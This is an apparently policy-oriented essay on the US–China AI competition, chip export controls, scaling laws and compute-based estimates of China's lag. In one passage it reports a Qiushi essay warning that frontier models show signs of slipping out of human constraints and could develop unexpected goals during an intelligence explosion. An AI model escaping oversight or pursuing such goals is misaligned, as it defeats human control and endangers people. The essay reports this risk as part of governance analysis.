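Semiconductors are the exception. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee, describes a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain in China. China's five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past the American controls. The Chinese government has a goal, a rival that makes it hurry, and a great deal of money committed, so it is in a race to make chips. But a government could want chips that badly for its economy, its army and its independence, without considering superintelligence at all.

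### What Chinese founders say

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, most resembles the rival that Americans describe. In July 2026 its co-founder, Tang Jie, announced a two-year plan called "Touch High" in a letter to employees. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026), whose title calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic, lists the four areas the plan will fund: long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang later described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

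Other founders have said similar things but laid out less of a plan. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2025 that the company was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen team makes some of the world's most popular open models, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself in a loop. Wu argues that a model trained on existing data can only absorb what people have already expressed, but one that acts in the physical world keeps getting new feedback and could eventually surpass its training. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

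Many Chinese researchers agree with Wu that intelligence needs a body. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world. A feedback loop that depends on factories and robots is much slower than one that runs in code, so people with this view have less reason to think a few months will be decisive. That may be why jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

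However, developers may pursue recursive self-improvement without using the term. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than a hundred new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the term, but Qian thinks both were doing it, with no intent to hide it, because automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also concentrating on coding agents. On this evidence the companies pass the test better than their government does. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI as Anthropic reports progress on it, so at least some of them are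 hurrying because of an American rival.

The Chinese companies have much smaller budgets than the American ones. Zhipu raised about $4 billion by selling shares in July 2026 and has to spend it by the end of 2027. The four big American companies together spend that much in a little over two days. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, which is less than $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion a year each.

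### Several races, or one with a head start

Chan argues that China is running several races, and that AGI isn't the main one. The first is for efficiency. DeepSeek, for instance, designed a way for a model to attend to only part of a long text, which saves computing power and memory. Zhipu has adopted this method. Chinese developers also compress their models aggressively so that they run on fewer or weaker chips.

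The United States and China are also racing for users. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download, adapt and run them for free. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen. Edelman reports that some American firms privately admit to using Chinese models despite feeling uneasy about them, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

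The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as NIO and Xiaomi are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. American companies may have better robot software, but Chan doubts they can match China's ability to manufacture at scale.

This describes well where Chinese effort goes, but it is a weaker argument against chip controls because the separate races overlap with the one Washington worries about. Methods that reduce the computing power needed to run a model also let a developer do more experiments with the same chips, and a model that can operate a factory for a week needs many of the same abilities as an automated researcher. The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means China does not believe in AGI.

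In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, the China analyst Dan Wang calls the competition a race and compares how well suited each country is to winning it. He describes the United States as a lawyerly society, which protects inventors and their fortunes, and China as an engineering state, which can concentrate resources on enormous projects. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the United States has added about 200. But American developers lead by six to nine months, by Wang's estimate, and have far more compute.

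Wang used to think that China would win in the long run if it could solve its shortage of chips, but has become more doubtful over the past year, partly because the gap in compute keeps widening and partly because of how China treats its entrepreneurs. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot know what happened to Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, when Beijing cracked down on technology companies in 2020. The government also restricts their purchases of Nvidia's chips because it wants them to use domestic ones.

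Those restrictions may be the best evidence of Beijing's priorities. A government that expected superintelligence within three years, and thought the first country to have it would dominate the rest, would let its developers buy every good chip they could find. Beijing is instead making its best companies use worse chips now so that China will have a stronger chip industry in the 2030s, which makes more sense for a long contest than for a short race.

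### Whether the shortage explains the modest aims

Chinese companies may be aiming lower because they have no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Qian argues that people who lack compute have a motive to believe in theories of intelligence in which compute isn't decisive. Americans, who have plenty of chips and fewer factories, have a motive to believe that compute is decisive.

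Scott Alexander makes a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He says China plans to be a fast follower, accepting models a year or two behind America's while it builds a chip industry. It would try to win by using those models in factories, drones and robots. Alexander adds that a leadership that truly believed in superintelligence would never accept such a gap, and makes an exception only for Liang.

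The chip controls can't have created Beijing's preference for deploying AI, although they may have strengthened it. China's 2017 AI plan already aimed to put AI into industry and public services, five years before the controls, and AI Plus resembles the "Internet Plus" policy from 2015. It is harder to tell how far the controls shaped the companies' priorities. Their intense focus on efficiency looks like a response to scarcity, and Zhipu made self-training models one of its four priorities once it had $4 billion to spend. Zhipu is only one company, but its choice suggests that Chinese ambitions would grow if the chips and money were available.

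Critics often cite China's modest aims as a reason to relax. But if the chip shortage explains those aims, then the controls helped to produce them, and lifting the controls could create the competitor that critics say doesn't exist. This reply should also worry supporters, because it turns both "China is racing" and "China is not racing" into arguments for controls, so that nothing Beijing did could count against them. The reply needs testable predictions, such as that Chinese developers who get more compute will move toward AGI and away from cheap applications.

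### The Qiushi essay

Alexander's claim that China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence became harder to defend in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide under the byline Qing Yuan. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

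The warning is one passage in a long essay that is mostly about the shortcomings of international AI governance and how to fix them. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the passage may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy. But the warning was deliberate, since Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version put online eleven days later, repeats it word for word.

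It was also consistent with what Chinese leaders had been saying. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements on the subject, including a call to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". China's plans for AI legislation have also changed in tone. In 2025 the State Council promised laws for the "healthy development" of AI. On November 3, 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Qing Yuan wants laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control at all times.

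Beijing's official theorists now take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, on which the American argument depends, but they draw a different conclusion from it. Aschenbrenner argued for getting there first, whereas Qing Yuan proposes governing it jointly, through the United Nations and a new international organisation based in Shanghai, and does not mention getting there first or slowing down. A hawk could reasonably reply that no government would announce in a magazine that it was racing, and that a party that understands what an intelligence explosion would mean is closer to wanting one of its own.

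### Whether talk of a race creates one

In his Cairo Review essay, Paul Triolo argues that the United States largely created the race. Bostrom wrote about the "decisive strategic advantage" that the first advanced AI might give its owner, but he did not have rival superpowers in mind. People in Washington applied the idea to China. When Triolo wrote in 2025, officials in Beijing knew of the theory but had probably not thought it through. Triolo sees a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which each government, afraid that the other is close to AGI, could steer chips to one or two favoured companies. Those companies would then become targets, and neither government would be willing to discuss safety while it thought it might lose.

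This account fits the evidence fairly well as a history of how governments came to talk about a race. Chinese planners wrote about factories and hospitals while American officials were writing about dominance. It fits the companies less well, since Liang and Tang have their own reasons for wanting AGI. Even if the idea of a race began in Washington, it could still turn out to describe what China later does. If American policy did create the race, the race would still be real, and the United States could not end it just by describing it differently.

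If the race is a self-fulfilling prophecy, Chinese policy should change after American moves, Chinese officials should cite those moves as their reason, and the change should be toward superintelligence. For chips, the first two have clearly happened. For AGI, the evidence is weaker. The phrase about exploring AGI entered the five-year plan eight months after the AI Action Plan declared a race, which could suggest a response, but Zheng had briefed the Politburo three months before the Action Plan came out. DeepSeek's success and the progress of the technology would explain China's growing interest just as well.

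There is better evidence of damage to cooperation. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the mechanism Triolo describes. Qing Yuan also blames repeated rounds of export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers, and says work on military AI and joint risk assessment has stalled as a result. But four days after Qing Yuan's essay appeared online, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, which would be surprising if the two governments were locked into a race.

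The Chinese government's policies on chips and models would be stronger evidence of whether it is racing to superintelligence. If it gave the country's best chips to one or two developers, told them to stop publishing their model weights, and lifted its restrictions on buying from Nvidia, that would suggest it thinks even a few months' delay matters.

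## How computing power turns into AI progress

Giving China's best chips to one or two developers would help them only if a lack of compute is slowing them down. The fourth premise of the case for chip controls is that it is. Nobody disputes that a company needs chips to train a model. But the controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, not none, so the useful question is how many months of delay a given shortage causes. The answer depends partly on what the developers would have used the chips for.

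### Training, experiments and inference

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next word across trillions of words of text and adjusting its weights to reduce the errors. A company short of chips can make the model smaller, train it on less text, or train it for longer. If training takes nine months instead of three, the company's methods are half a year older by the time it finishes.

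The training run that produces a finished model uses a small share of the compute that goes into developing it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training runs of models it released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The share for final runs was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

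Most of the remaining computing power goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that are never released. Experiments use so much because promising ideas often fail. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore test an idea on a small model and then on larger ones before risking a full training run on it. A company with fewer chips has to test fewer ideas or stop testing at a smaller scale, so it will miss some good ideas and occasionally waste a large run on a bad one.

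A follower can skip some of this work by watching what succeeds for the leader. If it does, final runs should take up a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't really. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training costs Denain and Wu had to guess.

A shortage of chips for inference used to be mainly a commercial problem, because an AI company had to turn customers away or serve them slowly. Since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the amount of compute available for inference also affects how good the answers are. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time a model reasons several times longer, so each further gain takes several times as much compute. Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times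 and the developer rewards the successful attempts, and most of the computation consists of running the model.

Inference matters most if AI models become workers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that policymakers who worry only about China matching the best American model overlook how many copies each country can run. A country with ten times the compute could have ten times as many AI workers of the same quality. RAND also expected the controls to hurt more as clusters grew. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more electricity and be harder to link together. The number of AI workers each chip can run is also rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each missing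 chip now means more lost work than it did a year ago.

### The scaling relation

The scaling laws that officials were following before they imposed the controls date from the late 2010s. A group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, found that models improved predictably as researchers made them larger and gave them more data. OpenAI then extended the result to the type of language model now in use, as Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, recount. Put simply, each time a developer multiplies training compute by the same factor, the model's avoidable error shrinks by the same proportion. In symbols:

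*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. *C* is the training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and *E* is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. Researchers find *A* and the exponent α by training many models of different sizes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of only 0.093. With that value, ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the avoidable error, and halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute. Slightly better prediction has nevertheless repeatedly come with abilities that people will pay for. Developers have therefore increased the compute for training frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The computing power of newly sold AI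 chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely.

By early 2025, the gains from training ever larger models on text had slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, and that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. Models kept improving, though, as developers moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which also use a lot of compute.

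Gupta and Reddie object that compute is a poor measure of danger. The Ukrainian army, for example, uses small AI models with millions of parameters, on boards about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H100. This is a good objection to using chip controls to keep AI out of weapons. It is weaker against the race argument, which concerns the most capable general models, because nobody has built one of those on hardware as limited as a drone's circuit board.

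### Getting more from the same chips

Developers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as one that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 3. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gain.

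Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very well. An often-cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 3 to 60. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose research produced the factor of 3, now guesses 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

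The margins are this wide partly because few companies disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow one level of capability for long. The high estimates also tend to measure something slightly different from the low ones, as the title of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests. Distilling an expensive model makes an old capability cheaper to reproduce but doesn't help anyone reach a new one, so the cost of catching up can fall faster than the cost of developing new capabilities.

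Critics of the controls often cite these gains. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI, because developers can now improve models with better algorithms and designs. However, whoever is ahead in the race can also use better algorithms.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens when everyone's methods improve together. In their model the performance *p* of an AI system depends on its compute budget *b* through the quality of the available methods, *p* = *f*(*b*), and the function *f* rises over time. A second function, which also rises, converts dollars into compute as chips get cheaper. This has two effects:

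- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so whoever has the largest budget reaches new levels first.

A Chinese developer matching last year's American model with a tenth of the compute is an example of the access effect. It is weak evidence that the developer can match this year's model, because American companies can use the same efficiency gains on ten times as many chips. Before DeepSeek became famous, CNAS forecast that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, but that developers without better chips would still be unable to afford to train frontier models.

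Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which the leader's advantage shrinks, such as when performance reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps. If AI levelled off in the same way, followers would catch up, and the controls would only have delayed them. The leader can also lose its advantage by publishing a model's weights. Companies pull further ahead when they keep their methods secret or raise their spending faster than their rivals.

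### How many months a compute advantage is worth

The two effects make it possible to convert a ratio of compute into a lag. Suppose that the leader always has *R* times the follower's compute, and that effective compute grows *g*-fold a year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. After *t* years it has grown by *g*ᵗ, so *g*ᵗ = *R*, and therefore

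lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a leader with ten times the compute. Ten is a round number, though Anthropic did spend more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Older estimates had the compute of notable models growing 4.1-fold a year and methods improving threefold, which makes *g* 12.3 and the lag 11 months. With Epoch's current figures, fivefold for compute and tenfold for methods, *g* is 50 and the lag is 7 months.

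Chinese models have also trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI's measurements. The agreement is partly luck, since both the ratio and the rate are rough, but the formula is at least plausible.

If the follower's compute stops growing, it can improve only through better methods. With a tenfold compute gap and methods that improve threefold a year, the follower needs about 25 months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will have advanced further. The table shows the results for other rates of progress in methods, assuming the same tenfold gap and a leader whose training compute grows fivefold a year.

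| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag while both sides' compute grows fivefold a year | Added lag if the ratio doubles to 20 | Time to reach the leader's present level if the follower's compute is frozen | Added lag for each year of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 3.6 months | 40 months | 8.4 months |
| 3× | 10 months | 3.1 months | 25 months | 7.1 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 2.1 months | 12 months | 4.9 months |
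| 50× | 5 months | 1.5 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |

If tighter rules only halve China's compute once, they add just two or three months to the lag for most of this range, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Stopping the growth of China's compute has a far larger effect, because the lag then increases every year. So supporters of the controls should care less about the size of the gap on any particular day than about whether Chinese developers' compute keeps growing as fast as their American rivals'. The table also shows that the faster algorithms improve, the less any restriction on chips delays China, which is why the rate of algorithmic progress matters so much to both sides.

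The formula implies that a lead in chips alone does not grow when progress speeds up, which weakens the idea that a short lead could become decisive. If AI took over research and effective compute began to grow a thousandfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be four months behind, and the leader would still have exactly ten times the follower's effective compute. In the earlier example of two developers six months apart, the leader's advantage grew from twofold to thirtyfold because the follower stayed six months behind as progress sped up. For its advantage to grow like that, the leader has to keep its new methods to itself.

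The formula's most important assumption is that a better method reaches both sides at once. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, makes the same simplification but acknowledges that secret algorithms or private data could slow the followers substantially. The formula can allow for some secrecy. If methods improve *m*-fold a year and reach the follower *d* years late, the lag grows by *d* × ln *m* / ln *g* years. For example, if methods improve tenfold a year and arrive six months late, a 7-month lag becomes about 10.5 months.

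Methods have often spread quickly, and not only for reasoning models. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 in seven months, with little public information to go on. But even a company that learned everything on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. American companies also read Chinese papers and hire Chinese researchers. Ho therefore doubts that copying, talent and training on rivals' outputs can together make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though Ho thinks training on rivals' outputs might reduce the shortage severalfold.

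### Whether better methods need compute

The formula also treats progress in methods as independent of compute. If researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, or to benefit from them, a chip shortage slows AI progress both directly and by reducing the gains from better methods. Studies of this seem to contradict each other.

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that most innovations had taken little compute to develop. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the experiments in the paper that introduced it to estimate the number of operations and the size of the hardware. A quarter of the innovations had needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the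 same mathematics, though testing them could still take a lot of chips. Barnett also found that limiting researchers to eight H100 chips, which fit in a single machine, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

Barnett concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it. But the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need the equivalent of around 1,000 H100s, which a large Chinese company could still spare.

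The numbers leave out most of the computing power that research requires. Published papers report the experiments that worked, and Barnett had no way to count the failures. If a laboratory tries ten ideas for each one it publishes, the true requirement is perhaps ten times higher. The catalogue also omits most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, and anything that companies such as OpenAI have kept secret. It gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 5 percent of the compute or 95 percent.

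In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly when there is a lot of compute. They trained small language models of two sizes with various methods switched on and off. The first group of methods, which included better ways of representing each word's position in a sentence, together gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. The second group made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This fits the idea that these methods need scale, but the experiment didn't reach a scale where they produced a gain, so the evidence for large gains comes from other researchers' published results. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can't stop all progress but may hold back the most important breakthroughs.

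Earlier research estimated that better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time to see how much each contributed, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. So they looked for methods whose benefit grows with scale, and found two.

Two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency that one research team could account for. The first was the replacement of LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word after another, by the transformer, which compares all the words at once and now underlies nearly all language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The second change was in how developers divide compute between a larger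 model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended too little data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected the balance in 2022. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold and the new balance reduces it 3.7-fold. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only twentyfold from better algorithms over the decade, less than from better hardware.

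This would be bad news for a country short of chips, but there is little evidence at the scale that matters. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extended the trend from there to budgets many thousands of times larger. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and thinks the pattern itself might change with scale. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

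Barnett and Gundlach can both be right, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find new methods, while Gundlach and colleagues measured who benefits from them. The transformer is an example. Its inventors needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight chips, yet it accounts for 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace. So a method can take little compute to invent and be free to copy, but still be worth hundreds of times more to whoever has a huge cluster. The controls would not stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas, but those ideas might do more for American companies than for Chinese ones.

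If most progress in methods depends on scale, the table above understates the wait for a follower whose compute is frozen. Suppose that 88 percent of a threefold yearly gain, again on a logarithmic scale, disappears when compute stops growing. The remaining gain is 1.14-fold a year, and the wait grows from 25 months to more than 17 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with an even stricter limit, in which better algorithms help only until they outrun the available compute, and capability then stops rising.

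That is probably too pessimistic about the follower. Chinese developers already use transformers and the corrected balance of data, and nobody knows whether the next improvements will depend on scale in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to growing compute because their compute was growing, and that with a fixed supply they would look for other methods. Barnett makes the same point with the proverb that scarcity breeds creativity.

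Some of the improvement also comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of the standard recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Chinese companies can produce well-filtered text about as well as American ones. But Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that would hardly show up in an experiment on small models.

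Ho pointed out in February 2026 that frontier models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would be strange if better methods helped only when compute grew. If all progress in methods depended on scale, a tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of about 17 months, the time it takes compute to grow tenfold at the current rate. Chinese models have lagged by much less than that on average. A shortage of chips probably does reduce what a developer gains from better methods, but nobody has measured by how much at the scale of today's models.

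### DeepSeek-V3

The most famous test of whether good methods can replace chips is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later used as the basis for its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. The reported total is about an eleventh of the 30.84 million hours Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta used better chips, H100s, and its model was no better than V3 and worse on some tests.

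V3 is a "mixture of experts", which contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word, whereas Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters every time. Sanderson and colleagues consider the comparison between V3 and Llama too muddled to show how much this design helps. They prefer a controlled test in which an earlier mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as a conventional one. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which let each chip do more operations in an hour, so the same number of chip-hours can represent different amounts of calculation.

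Comparing DeepSeek's model with Llama 3.1 makes DeepSeek look better. Llama 3.1 was five months older, which at the usual estimates of algorithmic progress explains a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in the difference between them. Meta also had plenty of chips and less reason to economise. But DeepSeek's chips put it at a disadvantage, since the H800 matches the H100 in peak calculation speed but moves data more slowly. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's figure altogether, and others suspect that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models.

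A larger omission is the research that came before the final run. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which cost between $4 million and $8 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for such chips. That is the kind of figure that alarmed investors. If DeepSeek divided its compute as MiniMax and Z.ai did, its research cost four to eight times as much as the final run. DeepSeek couldn't have known how to do the run so cheaply without that research.

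Even after these deductions, V3 was impressive engineering, and it shows that a company with far fewer chips can come close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that the controls don't matter. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that Washington banned a year later. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. V3's design also reduces calculation but needs more memory and fast connections between chips, because all the model's specialised parts have to be stored even when they are idle. The later controls restrict both memory and fast connections.

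### From more compute to faster research

So far the leader's extra chips have gone into larger training runs. The leader can also use them to speed up research, by running more experiments at once and, increasingly, by running more AI systems as researchers. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's compute, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The paper estimates that this may make the American laboratory's research roughly 1.9 times as fast, if the two laboratories' models are equally good.

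Research is hard to divide up, so three and a half times the chips give less than three and a half times the speed. A laboratory can test fifty ideas at once, but the best choice for the fifty-first may depend on the results of the first fifty, and somebody has to interpret them all. A simple model estimates the gain in speed by raising the compute ratio to a power smaller than one. Parrack's figures imply a power of about 0.51, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, and a company would need about four times the chips to do research twice as fast.

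That exponent is a guess. At 0.3, the same laboratory would be about 1.5 times as fast as its rival, and at 0.7 it would be 2.4 times as fast. Automated researchers might raise the exponent, since they can read each other's results instantly and work through the night. But in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of them could be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

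Faster research adds to the lag only if the results stay inside the laboratory. Suppose a follower's methods improve threefold a year, and a leader working 1.9 times as fast improves its own about eightfold. With complete secrecy, the lag would grow by around three months every year, even if the ratio of compute never changed. If every discovery leaked immediately, the leader's extra research would speed up both sides equally. Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories guarded their algorithms poorly, and Parrack says they are still not on course to keep out a determined government. As long as that is true, some of the research done on American chips will also speed up China's progress.

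## How much computing power each country's developers have

How much the controls can slow China depends on how much less compute Chinese developers have than American ones. In December 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan that the five largest American developers have, on average, about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. They give an 80 percent chance that the true ratio is between 6 and 18.

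With Epoch AI's estimates of current rates of progress, the lag formula gives about five and a half months for a sixfold gap and about nine months for an eighteenfold one, so the width of that range changes the estimated lag by only about three and a half months.

IFP wants the US government to tighten the controls, so its numbers deserve some suspicion. But it isn't obvious which way a bias would push them, since a large gap would suggest that the controls are working and a small one that they need strengthening.

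### Four ways to count

Pilz and Khan give several ratios, which answer different questions.

| What they compare | American advantage | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five largest developers, by processing speed | 10× | Who can train the best models |
| Average of the five largest developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2× | Who can run the most copies of a model |
| All AI compute located in each country | 11× | What each government could count on in a crisis |
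| All AI compute used by each country's companies | 8.1× | How much AI each economy can use |

To add up the computing power of different chips, researchers divide each chip's peak number of operations per second by that of a reference chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Nvidia's H100 as the reference, while Pilz and Khan use the newer B300, which is worth about 3.8 H100s. ChinaTalk warns that this measure is incomplete. Memory is a large part of what it leaves out. According to the specifications in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Huawei's Ascend 910C has about a fifth of the B300's processing speed but two-fifths of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to the processor. The imbalance is even greater in Nvidia's H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but is better at inference.

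The American rules limited chips' processing speed years before they limited memory, so China's chips are relatively good at moving data. This is probably why the gap shrinks from 10 times to 6.2 times when Pilz and Khan measure memory bandwidth. RAND argued that ten times the compute would give America ten times as many AI workers, but six times is probably a better guess, because memory bandwidth usually determines how fast a chip can run a finished model.

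However, both ratios overstate what Chinese chips can do, because they are calculated as if everything works. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, particularly in large clusters. According to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

The two national ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both ratios, the difference between 11 and 8.1 would mean that about a quarter of the compute Chinese companies use is outside China. The rule that ABC News reported in November 2026 targets this compute. Cutting all of it off would lengthen the lag by only about a month, according to the formula. The rule would matter more if Chinese companies had been planning to add most of their new compute abroad.

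### OpenAI, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents. ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, has about 350,000, and DeepSeek has 35,000.

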